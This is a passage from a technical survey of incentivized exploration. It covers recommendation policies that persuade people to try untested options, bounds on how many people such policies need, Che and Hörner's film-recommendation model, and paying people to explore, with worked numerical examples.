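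With more options, the designer tests them in descending order of prior mean, and "take option 3" has to be better than both option 1 and option 2. Let G be the smallest expected advantage, counting losses as zero, that any option has over a random mixture of the options before it. Collecting N results on each of K options, for a large enough N, then takes a number of people of order

(K × N / G) × log(1 / (G × p₀))

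where p₀ is the smallest starting probability. Because p₀ appears only inside a logarithm, even an exponentially small starting probability is affordable.

### Strong beliefs are expensive

A short argument gives a minimum for the number of people, whatever policy the designer uses. Suppose the designer wants to be certain that at least one of T people will try option 2, and let n be the number who do. All of them must expect to do at least as well as with option 1, so

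E[n × (μ₂ − μ₁)] ≥ 0

The designer would like n to be T whenever option 2 is better and 1 whenever it is worse. Even then, the inequality requires

T ≥ E[max(μ₁ − μ₂, 0)] / E[max(μ₂ − μ₁, 0)]

In Kremer and colleagues' worked example, the right-hand side is 2.6/0.6, or about 4.3, so the designer needs at least five people. The best policy uses six.

The minimum rises extremely fast as people become more certain that option 1 is better. The table assumes people expect option 1 to satisfy 60% of diners and option 2 to satisfy 40%, with approximately normal uncertainty around both figures.

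| Standard deviation of beliefs about option 1 | Standard deviation of beliefs about option 2 | Minimum number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 41 |
| 5 points | 5 points | 4,100 |
| 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 4.4 billion |
| 2.5 points | 10 points | 200 |

Halving the standard deviation of people's prior beliefs is like giving everybody four times as much prior experience, and the number of people needed grows exponentially with that experience. Sellke and Slivkins prove that, as long as beliefs are not extremely concentrated, the number their method needs is at most polynomial in the minimum any method needs. A better method could therefore need far fewer people, but it could not reduce the growth from exponential to polynomial.

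The last row of the table covers the common case of an established option and a new one, where the result is more encouraging. For two options with Beta priors, Sellke and Slivkins show that the exponential factor depends only on the weaker of the two beliefs. Strong beliefs about one familiar option add only a polynomial factor, but strong beliefs about both can still lead to an exponential one.

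The number of options usually matters much less. If every option has some chance of beating the highest prior mean, the number of people needed to collect a fixed number of results grows only in proportion to K. Otherwise, it can grow exponentially. Suppose a dull restaurant can't satisfy more than 40% of diners, and each of its rivals is equally likely to satisfy any share from 0 to 100%. Someone told to go to the dull restaurant could pick a rival at random instead, so the recommendation is good for her only if the rivals average below 40%. The chance of this is 40% with one rival, 14% with ten and about 1 in 4,000 with a hundred. With a hundred rivals, though, the dull restaurant is almost never the best, so the designer loses almost nothing by leaving it untried.

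### Which options people will ever try

Some options remain untried however large the crowd is. With independent priors, and apart from a degenerate case, Sellke and Slivkins show that a designer who relies on messages can get option i tried if and only if

Pr(μ_j < E[μ_i]) > 0 for every other option j

This condition, called pairwise non-dominance, extends the earlier condition for two options. It is enough to check each rival separately, because if each of several independent rivals might disappoint, there is some chance that they all will.

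Suppose restaurant A satisfies between 50% and 70% of diners, and people expect B to satisfy 55% and C to satisfy 45%. The designer can then persuade diners to try B, but not C. If C has some chance of being the best of the three, regret grows in proportion to T under every policy that relies on messages alone.

With correlated priors, the results on one option can determine whether people will try another. If B and C share a chef, an excellent record at B may make C attractive enough to recommend. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) therefore finds the explorable options step by step, checking after each new result whether any others can now be explored. Its model also allows several people to act at once and affect one another, like drivers who congest a road. It measures regret against the best that any acceptable policy could achieve in a single round, so options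 that nobody can be persuaded to try don't add to regret. Regret stays below a constant if payoffs are fixed and grows like log T if they are noisy.

### Options that share parts or features

Large sets of options are often structured so that a result on one option reveals something about others. For example, a driving route might have ten stages with two alternative road segments at each. That makes 1,024 possible routes but only 20 segments, and each trip gives information about ten of those segments.

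*Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) studies options made up of d parts, whose payoffs are independent and observed separately. Under mild conditions on the priors, people follow Thompson sampling's recommendations once the designer has enough results on each part. The number of results needed is polynomial in d, even if the number of options is exponential in d. But the paper's methods for collecting these results may take a number of people exponential in d, or even in d³.

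*Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) adapts the compounding method to this problem. The number of people needed is a polynomial in d divided by λ, which measures how much the designer could offer people if it knew the true payoffs. This number no longer grows exponentially with d unless λ is exponentially small.

Sellke also treats options that share features instead of parts. Each option has a list A of d numbers describing its features, and its average payoff is A·ℓ, where ℓ lists the unknown value of each feature. The designer needs enough data in every direction, so that no combination of features goes untested. If the prior for ℓ is uniform over a suitably rounded convex region and the options are clearly distinct, a polynomial amount of this data is enough for people to follow Thompson sampling's recommendations.

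Shared features can also work against the designer. With independent options, more data never makes people less willing to follow Thompson sampling, but Sellke gives an example with three options and two features in which more data makes them less willing. At first, all three options have the same expected payoff, so people accept any recommendation. After a single result, someone who is told to take option 1 would rather take option 3.

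Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling*, show that Thompson sampling can work with much more general priors and messages. Their designer draws a complete set of payoffs from its current beliefs and sends a message that depends on the draw through a fixed, announced rule. The message could name the best option or rank all of them. With a ranking, someone who finds her first choice closed can go to the next one.

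Their result requires that every message has some chance of being the right one and that, when it is right, the option it recommends is better on average than each alternative. With enough data, the draw is close to the truth, so the message is nearly as useful as one from a designer who knows the payoffs. The argument does not need independent priors. For K options with independent payoffs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, about K³ log K results on each option are enough to make full rankings acceptable, again leaving out a constant. Kalvit and colleagues take the initial data as given, so their result does not make the data easier to collect.

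### Corners and smooth surfaces

When options share features, the number of people needed to collect initial data depends on the shape of the set of options. Sellke constructs a set with corners for which this number must grow exponentially in d, the number of features. In a version with 100 features, some options combine the first 99, each in a positive or negative amount, and two others use only the last. People expect the first 99 features to be valuable, and the option that uses all of them positively has an average reward of 0.124, with a standard deviation of about 0.022. The two options that use the last feature never give a reward above 0.01.

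To get the last feature tried, the designer must send a message that lowers the popular option's expected payoff to 0.01. That payoff depends on 99 independent values, which are very rarely low together. By a rough calculation, the message is credible only if the designer sends it to fewer than one person in five million, so it takes more than five million people to be certain that somebody has tried the last feature.

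*Geometry Meets Incentives* proves that this exponential barrier disappears if the options fill a d-dimensional ball, which has no corners. The prior may be correlated, but every direction must have some minimum uncertainty and some chance of a clearly positive payoff, and extreme payoffs must be rare. The number of people needed is then polynomial in d and in the amount of data required, and depends only logarithmically on the chance that a direction pays off.

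A ball helps because even slight news changes which option is best. Suppose there are two features with expected values of 0.5 and 0. The best option in the ball is then (1, 0), which reveals nothing about the second feature. If some news raises the second expected value to 0.01, the best option moves to about (0.9998, 0.02), and people who choose it produce a little evidence about the second feature. The designer collects many results and tells later people only whether the results suggest the second feature is good or bad. This news is stronger, so their best option moves at least twice as far. The first shift may be exponentially small in d, but the number of doublings needed is then only proportional to d.

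At a corner, by contrast, a little new information usually doesn't change the best option, so there is no change to amplify. The proof covers only sets of options shaped like balls, although its approach may extend to other smooth shapes. The result therefore suits products whose features a designer can blend in any proportion, rather than a menu of separate restaurants, which has corners.

### Several decisions in a row

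Some people face a sequence of decisions, like a driver who chooses a turning at each junction or a patient whose treatment has several stages. Simchowitz and Slivkins (2021) model this in *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* with S possible situations, A actions in each and H steps per person. A plan specifies an action for every situation at every step, so there are A^(SH) plans. The designer wants to see every reachable combination of situation, action and step at least once.

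If a designer treated each plan as a separate option, the number of people needed could grow exponentially with the number of plans. Simchowitz and Slivkins reduce this to exponential growth in S × A × H, the number of combinations of situation, action and step. Their main result assumes that the payoffs of different combinations are independent of one another and of how actions lead from one situation to the next.

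The designer divides the crowd into long phases. In each phase, one randomly chosen person sees a record with invented, very low payoffs for every combination that the designer has already explored, and everyone else sees the true payoffs. People know this rule, but each phase is so long that anyone who sees very low payoffs should think they are far more likely to be real than invented, and so picks a plan that leads to something new. The record covers only the trips of people who had seen invented payoffs, so their choices give no clues about the true payoffs.

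By the revelation principle, the designer can recommend the plan that a person would choose after seeing invented data, without having to show them the data.

The guarantee is still far from practical. A phase must contain about

6H / (r × C^(SAH))

people, where r is the lowest expected payoff of any combination and C is the smallest chance that a combination pays no more than r/(2H). With three situations, two actions, two steps and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is 0.5 and C is 1/8. There are only 12 combinations to explore, but each phase would need about 1.6 trillion people.

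## Recommending a new product over time

When the designer has only one new product to recommend, the problem can again be solved exactly, even if most trials reveal nothing. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) models a platform that has just released a product such as a film. Users arrive in a continuous flow, and each decides once whether to watch. A good film is worth 1 to everybody and a bad one 0. Watching costs c, which could be a price or the value of an evening spent on something else. Everyone initially believes that the film is good with probability p0. If p0 is below c, nobody watches without further information.

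The designer learns through good news, which proves that the film is good and never arrives for a bad one. If the film is good, the news arrives at a rate of

λ(ρ + α)

where α is the share of users who watch, λ sets the overall pace, and ρ stands for independent sources, such as the platform's own research or fans who would watch anyway. The more people watch, the sooner the news tends to arrive. As long as there is none, the designer's belief that the film is good, p, keeps falling.

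Users know the designer's policy and when the film came out, but each sees only their own recommendation. Once the designer has good news, it recommends the film to everyone. Before that, it recommends the film to a randomly chosen share of users without any evidence that the film is good. Che and Hörner call these recommendations "spam".

### How many unfounded recommendations users will accept

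Let g be the probability that good news has arrived by now. The designer's belief is 1 if it has and p if it hasn't, and the average must equal the prior:

g + (1 − g)p = p0

This gives g = (p0 − p)/(1 − p). If the designer sends unfounded recommendations to a share α of users, a user who receives a recommendation believes that the film is good with probability

(g + (1 − g)αp) / (g + (1 − g)α)

She watches if this is at least c, which is the same as

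(1 − g)α(c − p) ≤ g(1 − c)

The right side is her expected gain from genuine recommendations and the left side is her expected loss from unfounded ones. Substituting for g gives the largest share that users will accept:

α = (1 − c)(p0 − p) / ((1 − p0)(c − p))

The formula applies while p is below c, and the share cannot exceed 1. If p0 is below c, the share never reaches 1, because users would learn nothing from a recommendation that everybody always gets and would keep their prior belief.

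If p0 = 0.4 and c = 0.5, the share is zero at release, when p is still 0.4. It rises to 42% when p has fallen to 0.3 and to 56% when p has fallen to 0.2. When p is 0.3, good news has arrived with probability 1/7, and a newcomer has a 50% chance of getting a recommendation. Five in seven of these recommendations are unfounded, but the film is still good in 30% of those cases. Overall, a recommended film is good with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the newcomer to follow the recommendation.

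### A slow start and a sudden stop

The designer also has to decide when to give up on the film. At belief p, one more viewer loses c − p on average. In return, that viewer may produce the good news, from which everybody later would benefit. The independent sources might have produced the same news eventually, which makes the discovery less valuable. If the designer discounts the future at rate r, the cost and the benefit are equal when

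c − p = λp(1 − c) / (r + λρ)

and the solution is the stopping belief

p* = c(r + λρ) / (r + λρ + λ(1 − c))

Che and Hörner prove that the best policy is to send as many unfounded recommendations as users will accept until the belief reaches p*, and then none.

Suppose λ is 1 per month, ρ is 0.1 and the discount rate is 10% a month. The stopping belief is then 1/7, or about 14%. If no news arrives, the policy develops as follows.

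| Months since release | Designer's belief without news | Chance that good news would have arrived by now | Share who get an unfounded recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 8% | 28% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 14% | 42% |
| 2.3 | 20% | 25% | 56% |
| 2.9 | 14% | 30% | 60%, then 0% |

The designer can't over-recommend at release because users know that no news could have arrived yet. Later the designer grows more pessimistic, but users can't see this. They only know that good news has had more time to arrive, so they find a recommendation more credible. Early learning makes later tests acceptable, as it does with the thresholds for people in a known line. After 2.9 months every recommendation is genuine, and the independent sources may still discover a good film.

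A designer who could give orders would make everybody watch from the first day and stop at the same belief. Under full disclosure, nobody would watch until the independent sources had produced good news. The table compares the three policies. The last column shows the total of everybody's discounted payoffs, where one unit is a payoff of 1 to each of a month's users.

| Policy | Months until a good film has a 75% chance of being discovered | Total payoff |
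|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 13.9 | 1.00 |
| Best recommendations | 2.9 | 1.30 |
| First best | 1.3 | 1.42 |

Recommendations therefore recover about 70% of what full disclosure loses compared with the first best. The burden falls on users who arrive before the stop. Their expected payoff is zero, because the designer adds as many non-genuine recommendations as the genuine ones can make credible.

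If p0 is at least c, recommendations can achieve the first best. With a prior of 0.6 and a cost of 0.5, the designer can recommend the film to everyone until the belief reaches p*. Users learn nothing from the recommendation but are willing to watch anyway. Under full disclosure, they would stop too early, as soon as the belief fell below 0.5.

This pattern depends on good news arriving faster than bad news. Che and Hörner also consider products whose faults emerge faster than their merits, so the absence of news is encouraging. In that case, if the prior is low, the designer sends no unfounded recommendations until its belief has risen far enough, and then sends as many as users will accept.

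### Why something else must come first

If ρ is zero, the process never starts. Users know that any recommendation must be a request to test the product, so they all ignore it, as in the case where option 1 could never disappoint.

A very small independent source is enough, though. If ρ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example, a good film takes 4.5 months instead of 2.9 to reach a 75% chance of discovery. Under full disclosure it would take 139 months. A little initial credibility lets the designer persuade a few people to watch the film, which makes later recommendations more credible.

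Che and Hörner's example of an independent source is the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs by some 450 attributes. In their numerical example, a designer who can choose how much to spend on research spends the most when the product is released. Research is most valuable then because users contribute almost no information themselves, and because credibility gained early leads to more credibility later.

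Users who follow every recommendation without question can also start the process. Suppose they make up 20% of the crowd and there are no independent sources. In the example, the designer should recommend the film to everybody for about 20 days, although only these users will follow the recommendation. By then, enough of them have watched the film that the designer is likely enough to have received good news for the other users to follow recommendations too, even if 20% of users are sent unfounded ones. The designer therefore cuts back to that share and increases it gradually.

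### Ratings that everybody can see

The policy works only if recommendations are private. If everyone could see that the designer had recommended the film to only some users, they would know that the designer had no good news about it. Che and Hörner therefore work out a separate policy for public recommendations, such as product ratings.

The designer cannot simply plan to start recommending the film on a certain day. The chance that good news arrives on exactly that day is negligible, so users would dismiss the recommendation. It has to start at a random time instead. If no good news has arrived, the probability that it has started by time t is

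F(t) = (1 − e^(−λρt)) / (K − e^(−λρt))

where K is c/(1 − c), the odds at which users are just willing to watch, divided by the prior odds p0/(1 − p0). In the example, K is 1.5, and the probability is 16% after one month and 34% after 2.9 months. Once the designer starts, everybody watches until the belief falls to p*. Later users have no reason to change their minds, because the recommendation would have continued with or without good news. If the designer hasn't started after 13.9 months, when the independent sources alone have brought the belief down to p*, it never will without news. The probability of this is 40%. Learning is slower on average than with private recommendations, and total payoff is lower.

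### When full disclosure is best

If the prior is below p*, a trial isn't worthwhile even for a designer who can dictate choices. Full disclosure then achieves the first best.

It can also be the best policy when trials would be worthwhile. *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, lets users choose when to ask for a recommendation, which each can do only once. Many would rather wait and benefit from other people's trials. If users discounted the future at the designer's rate, everybody who arrived in the first 6.9 months of the example would wait until the end of that period, even under full disclosure. To get some of them to test the film, the designer must make testing at least as attractive as waiting. The designer can then no longer reduce testers' expected payoff to zero, and so can send fewer unfounded recommendations at any given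 belief.

If the independent sources are productive enough, these tests aren't worthwhile and full disclosure is best. If the sources are weak, the best policy begins with a blackout, in which the designer withholds all recommendations, even genuine ones. Those who have been waiting then all come forward at once, and the designer sends unfounded recommendations to many of them, then gradually reduces that share. An abrupt stop would tempt the last testers to wait a little longer, so the designer continues testing even below p*, where a trial is not worthwhile in itself.

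The designer may also not know what watching costs each user. Che and Hörner show that full disclosure is always best if these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Users whose cost is below the disclosed belief then watch without persuasion. Unfounded recommendations would add viewers, but they would also make users with high costs ignore genuine ones.

An example with two types of users shows how much private costs matter. The prior is 0.5, half the users have a cost of 0.52, and the other half have a cost of 0.55. If the designer can observe these costs, it sends unfounded recommendations to both types and stops sending them after 1.22 units of time. If it can't, it stops after 0.11 units, and until then the higher-cost users ignore every recommendation.

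Without commitment, the designer would lose its credibility, and the outcome would be the same as under full disclosure.

### A standard that falls and then rises

*Information Design for Social Learning on a Recommendation Platform* (Lyu, 2024) allows for feedback that is never conclusive, just as one viewer's enthusiasm rarely proves that a film is good. The designer's belief that the product is good can therefore rise or fall after each trial. The product is available for a fixed number of periods, and one user arrives in each. The designer also has a private signal before the first user arrives.

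The best policy sets a standard for each period and recommends the product if the designer's belief is above it. The standard starts high, falls for a while and then rises until the end of the product's life.

In Lyu's numerical example, a good product has a payoff of 1, a bad one has a payoff of −1, and the prior probability that the product is good is 20%. There are 25 periods, and each signal is normally distributed around the true payoff with a standard deviation of 3. A user who knew the designer's belief that the product is good would accept a recommendation only if that belief were at least 50%. The first user knows only that the designer has one signal. She will accept a recommendation if at least half of the products that meet the designer's standard are good. This puts the standard at a belief of about 43%, which fewer than 4% of products meet.

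Suppose the designer kept the same standard in the second period. Some products recommended to the first user would disappoint and drop below it. Those that remain would be better on average, so the second user would be strictly better off following the recommendation. The designer can therefore lower the standard to admit some products that just missed it before. The standard keeps falling in this way until about the tenth period, when it is so low that testing even less promising products would not be worthwhile. It then rises because fewer people remain to benefit from each test, and returns to 50% in the last period.

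Lyu proves this by assigning a shadow price to each period's incentive constraint, which measures how much the total payoff would rise if the constraint were loosened slightly. These shadow prices can be chosen so that they never rise over time. The constraint therefore binds in the early periods and stops mattering later, when the designer can use the same standards as one who gives orders. More frequent arrivals or more informative feedback lower the standard in every period except the first and last. They make each test more valuable and users more willing to trust the designer's information.

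Because the standard can fall, the designer may also drop a young product and recommend it again later. In the example, a signal of −1 lowers a belief of 44% to 39%, which is below the initial standard. The designer stops recommending the product, but resumes if the standard later falls below 39%. Late in the product's life the standard only rises, so if the designer drops the product then, they never recommend it again.

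The two models differ mainly in what a trial can reveal. In Che and Hörner's model, all products of the same age without good news look equally promising, so the designer can only choose how many users to send to them. In Lyu's model, feedback is inconclusive, so some products look better than others and the designer can start with the most promising. Lyu's standard falls over time and Che and Hörner's share grows, both because users trust a designer more when it has had time to learn.

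The stopping belief rises at the end because the product has a limited life. In Che and Hörner's model, the product has no final date, so a discovery at a given belief is worth the same whenever it happens, and the stopping belief stays constant.

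## Paying people to try what looks worse

All the recommendation policies so far rely on the designer knowing something that people don't. If everyone can see every past outcome, as on a site that publishes every review, the designer can only make an option more attractive by paying people to take it. Cohen and Mansour call payments the simplest way to get people to explore.

### The smallest payment that works

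A newcomer who sees the record takes the option with the highest sum of expected payoff and payment. To get a particular option tested, the designer must therefore offer at least

payment = expected payoff of the best-looking option − expected payoff of the option to be tested

if people accept when indifferent. In the running example, if the first person got 0.6 from option 1, the second needs 0.2 to try option 2, which pays 0.4 on average.

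Paying the first person to start with option 2 is cheaper on average than waiting to pay someone until option 1's payoff is public. The first person needs only 0.1, the difference between the prior means. Once option 1's payoff is public, the payment needed is that payoff minus option 2's prior mean. This gap still averages 0.1, but the designer has to pay it when it is positive and gets nothing back when it is negative.

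| Policy for 1,000 people who see everything | Expected payment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 | about 72 |
| Pay the second person to test option 2 if necessary | 0.18 | about 0.5 |
| Pay the first person to test option 2 | 0.10 | 0.3 |

The last row is the first best.

When payoffs are noisy, the designer may have to pay people to take the option that is in fact better. Wang and Huang (2018), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, give an example where two options have true averages of 0.9 and 0.1, but early luck has made their observed averages 0.1 and 0.9. The designer must pay someone 0.8 to choose the first option, which adds no regret. Without payment, they will choose the second, which adds 0.8 to regret.

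### What a budget can guarantee

Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014) worked out in *Incentivizing exploration* how much payoff a designer can secure with a given amount of money. In their model, everybody sees the record, and the options are independent. Each person's payoff and payment count γ times as much as the previous person's, where γ is between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the line ends after each person with probability 1 − γ.

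Let OPT be the total discounted payoff that a designer who gives orders could expect. A budget of b × OPT can guarantee a payoff of ρ × OPT if some policy achieves this in every possible problem. Frazier's abstract in the MIT Operations Research Center's *Spring 2016 Seminar Series* (2016) gives the boundary. The guarantee is possible if

√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ

and impossible if the left side is smaller than the right. Here b is the share of OPT spent and 1 − ρ is the share lost. Solving for the payoff gives

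ρ = 1 − (√γ − √b)²

for budgets up to γ. On the boundary, the designer pays for exploration with some probability q at each step in the hardest problems, spends γq² and loses γ(1 − q)². With γ = 0.9, this gives the following figures.

| Chance of paid exploration at each step | Budget, as a share of OPT | Guaranteed payoff, as a share of OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1/4 | 5.6% | 49% |
| 1/3 | 10% | 60% |
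| 1/2 | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 2/3 | 40% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 100% |

Spending the first 10% of OPT on payments raises the guarantee by 50 percentage points, while the last 50% raises it by only 10. Most problems are much easier than the hardest ones. In the running example, OPT is 6.7 at γ = 0.9, and paying the first person 0.1 is enough to achieve it. That payment is 1.5% of OPT, a budget that in general guarantees only 32% of OPT.

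### Mixing free choice with paid exploration

Under the policy behind the guarantee, the designer tosses a biased coin for each person. With probability q, the designer offers the smallest payment that gets her to take the option an optimal exploration plan would try next. Otherwise the designer offers nothing and she chooses freely. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) restates the argument for the guarantee in a more general form. The argument has three steps, illustrated here with q = 1/3 and γ = 0.9.

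1. Suppose the best-looking option is worth x and the plan's choice is worth y. A free choice yields x, while a paid one yields y and costs x − y. If the designer counts each unit of money as two units of payoff, a step is worth (2/3)x + (1/3)(y − 2(x − y)) on average, which is exactly y. The gains from free choices offset the payments.
2. The plan advances only one step in three, so its discoveries come later. This has the same effect as discounting the plan's steps more heavily, with a factor of 0.75 instead of 0.9. The designer therefore uses the plan that is optimal for 0.75.
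3. Frazier and colleagues prove that lowering the factor from γ to η leaves the best achievable total at no less than (1 − γ)²/(1 − η)² of its former value, which is 16% here. Each step of the slowed-down plan also counts for more than one person, which multiplies the total by (1 − η)/(1 − γ) = 2.5 and brings it to 40% of OPT.

Payoff minus twice the payments is therefore at least 40% of OPT. If the payments come to 10% of OPT, the payoff is at least 60% of OPT, as in the table. In other problems, the designer adjusts q until the payments use up the budget, and the guarantee never falls below 60%.

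No policy can guarantee more, because of a family of problems called "diamonds in the rough". Suppose option 1 always pays 0.1, and the supply of untested options is endless. Each untested option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 25 every time, and otherwise it always pays nothing. Trying one is worth 0.025 on average to the person who does it, so she needs a payment of 0.075 to match option 1. But a success is worth 250 in total to her and everyone after her, so each test is worth 0.25 on average.

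A designer who gives orders would keep testing new options until one succeeded, for a total payoff of about 2.5. Without payments, everybody takes option 1, for a total of 1. Paying for a test at every step would cost about 0.75, so a budget of 0.25, or 10% of OPT, covers a third of the steps. The total payoff is then about (1/3) × 2.5 + (2/3) × 1 = 1.5, which is 60% of OPT. Better timing can't make the budget cover more steps, since a failed test gives no information about the other options. The match becomes exact as successes become rarer and larger.

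### Payments in a long line

If later people count as much as earlier ones, total payments can be tiny compared with total payoffs. Wang and Huang study people who go by average past payoffs, after somebody has tried each option once. The designer recommends the option with the highest value of

average so far + √(2 log t / n)

where t is the person's place in line and n is the number of earlier visits to that option. The second term is a bonus for unfamiliarity. It also limits the payment, because an option can only overtake the best-looking one if its bonus covers the gap between their averages. Payments for an option therefore shrink as people learn about it.

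Regret and total payments both grow only logarithmically with T. If two restaurants satisfy 50% and 60% of diners, Wang and Huang's bound on payments for a crowd of a million is worth about 2,200 good meals. They also prove that any method whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T must, in some problems, pay at least in proportion to log T.

*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to infinitely many options that vary along d dimensions, with similar options having similar payoffs. The designer tests only a grid of them. Regret and total payments are then both at most of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), ignoring logarithms. For a crowd of a million, this is 10,000 with one dimension and 100,000 with four, ignoring constants as well.

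These methods assume that the designer knows how people will respond to offers of money. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this knowledge, regret against the best fixed payment grows in proportion to T when people of several unknown types arrive in the worst possible order. Regret grows more slowly in two special cases, including one where the designer knows in advance which option each type would choose.

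### Different tastes and different needs for money

Differences between people usually make exploration cheaper. Suppose option 1 has given a reward of 0.9 in the running example, so most people need a payment of 0.5 to try option 2. One person in ten enjoys option 2 by 0.3 more than the others and needs only 0.2. If the designer offers everybody 0.2, most people refuse, but it takes only ten people on average to find one who accepts. The delay does little harm, because those who refuse take option 1, as they would have without the offer.

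Chen, Frazier and Kempe (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users*, prove a general result of this kind. Each option has several unknown attributes, such as a restaurant's food and noise level, and people weigh them differently. The designer knows how these preferences are distributed but not what any one person likes. The designer pays people only to try options that few have tried and that the next person would otherwise be unlikely to choose.

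If each option is the favourite of at least a fixed share of people, total payments stay below a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the crowd. Once an option's estimates are reasonably accurate, the people who like it best keep choosing it without payment. If there are finitely many types of preference, regret also stays below a constant.

In general, though, the limit on payments is proportional to e^(2/s). This factor is 55 if s is one half but almost 500 million if s is one tenth. Chen and colleagues replace the exponential factor with a polynomial when the designer knows s or there are finitely many types.

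Differences in people's circumstances sometimes make payments unnecessary. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) compares paid exploration with free choice in this setting. Free choice did well on real data, but paid exploration consistently beat it on some synthetic data.

People also differ in how much they value money. Han and colleagues show that a designer who can observe each person's value for money should pay only people above a threshold. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the value people place on one unit of money is spread evenly from 0 to 2 units of payoff. A designer who can't observe these values can guarantee that payoff minus payments is at least 55% of OPT. A designer who can observe them can guarantee at least 62% by paying only people who value a unit of money at 0.85 or more.

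### Reports from people who were paid

People may rate an option more highly if they were paid to try it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift*, cite business studies in which customers who received discounts or coupons gave higher ratings. An inferior option could then look best, and people would keep choosing it after the payments stopped.

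In their model, a person who receives a payment of c reports her true payoff plus a bias of at most l × c, and nobody can separate the two. Regret and total payments still grow only like log T, because payments for an option shrink as visits accumulate, and the bias shrinks with them. The bound on regret is proportional to (l + 1)² and the bound on payments to l + 1. If l = 1, the regret bound is four times as high as without bias and the payment bound is twice as high.

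The result depends on small payments causing only small biases. That assumption would fail if even the smallest coupon made people add 0.2 to their ratings out of gratitude. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) makes the same assumption for options whose payoffs change over time, as do Chakraborty and colleagues for infinite sets of options.

### Paying people to leave a cascade

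When people have private signals and see only earlier choices, a payment can make choices informative again, but it must not be too large. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time, a correct choice pays 1, and the first two people have gone to restaurant A. The third person must be paid 0.4 to go to B if her signal favours B, and 0.85 if it favours A. If the offer is between these amounts, she goes to B only if her signal favours B, so her choice reveals her signal. A higher offer sends her to B whatever her signal, so later people would attribute her choice to the payment.

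If she turns down the offer and goes to A, the evidence for A grows, and the designer must offer the next person at least 0.69 to follow a signal for B. The offers must keep rising in this way, but Brandl and colleagues showed that the designer rarely has to pay them.

*Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (2024) derives a subsidy that can move a crowd from a wrong cascade to a correct one that lasts after the subsidy ends. In the 100-person simulations in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), subsidies almost always started within the first ten choices. The need for them soon fell, except when signals were right only 51% of the time.

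### Payments or withheld information

The payment needed to get someone to try an option depends on how much worse it looks, not on how sure people are about it. If people expect one restaurant to satisfy 60% of diners and another 40%, a payment worth a fifth of a good meal is enough to get someone to try the second. By Sellke and Slivkins' minimum, a designer who uses only recommendations can need dozens of people to guarantee one visit, or billions if people are very sure of those percentages. However, when people have good reason to be that sure, a visit is less likely to lead to a useful discovery.

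Payments can also get people to try an option when recommendations can't. If option 1 pays between 1 and 5 and option 2 between −5 and 5, nobody will test option 2 just because the designer recommends it. Paying the first person 3 to test it is enough, and the result raises each later person's payoff by 0.27 on average. The payment is worthwhile if at least 12 people follow.

With recommendations, early people bear the expected loss from exploring, whereas payments shift it to whoever funds the designer, so testers expect to do as well as if they had chosen freely. A designer who can both pay and recommend needs less money and should spend it on the second person, as in Kremer and colleagues' model. Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, studies a designer who deals with the same person repeatedly, such as Uber with a driver. That designer should pay only after committing to reveal everything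 from then on, because the promise of better information is itself a reward, though not for someone who chooses only once.

Recommendations and payments also produce different samples. A designer who recommends options can pick testers at random, and if people are alike and follow the advice, their results are representative. With payments, people select themselves. Han and colleagues note that a professional photographer may be much less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera for a discount, so a discount on an untested camera would mostly attract amateurs' reviews. Unpaid reviews also have selection bias, because they come from people who already expected to like the product.

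Payments require less trust than recommendations. A person who sees the record can check whether the payment makes up for the option's poorer prospects, so she only has to believe that the record is genuine and that she will be paid. To follow a recommendation without seeing the data behind it, she must trust that the designer is keeping to its announced rule.

The designer must be able to verify what people chose. Han and colleagues show that a designer who sees only people's payoffs can't get them to take the right options. A funding agency, for example, may not know whether a scientist achieved a result by pursuing an ambitious plan or by chance.

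## People who know or believe things the designer does not

Recommendations work as planned only if the designer can predict how people will respond to them. Chakarov and colleagues list three assumptions that make this possible: people know nothing about past payoffs except what the designer tells them, everyone starts with the same prior, and anyone who is indifferent follows the recommendation. Most of the schemes also assume that people have the same tastes. In practice, the first assumption can fail because a driver may hear a traffic report on the radio, or a diner may have a friend who ate at the new restaurant last week.

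### News the designer cannot see

Suppose in the running example each person after the first has a 50% chance of privately seeing all past choices and payoffs. This does little harm if the designer knows who has seen them, because the designer can recommend to those people whatever they would choose anyway and use the usual scheme for the rest.

Once option 1 has yielded more than 0.4, an informed person would refuse a recommendation of option 2, which yields only 0.4 on average. A designer who can't tell who is informed therefore can't recommend option 2 in a way that everyone would accept. A designer who made only recommendations that everyone would accept would lose about 72 in a crowd of 1,000, the same as under full disclosure.

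But the designer needs only one person to try option 2, so Chakarov and colleagues let the designer repeat the request until someone follows it. Informed people refuse, and an uninformed person arrives after two people on average. Expected regret for the crowd of 1,000 is then about 0.6, compared with 0.5 if nobody is informed.

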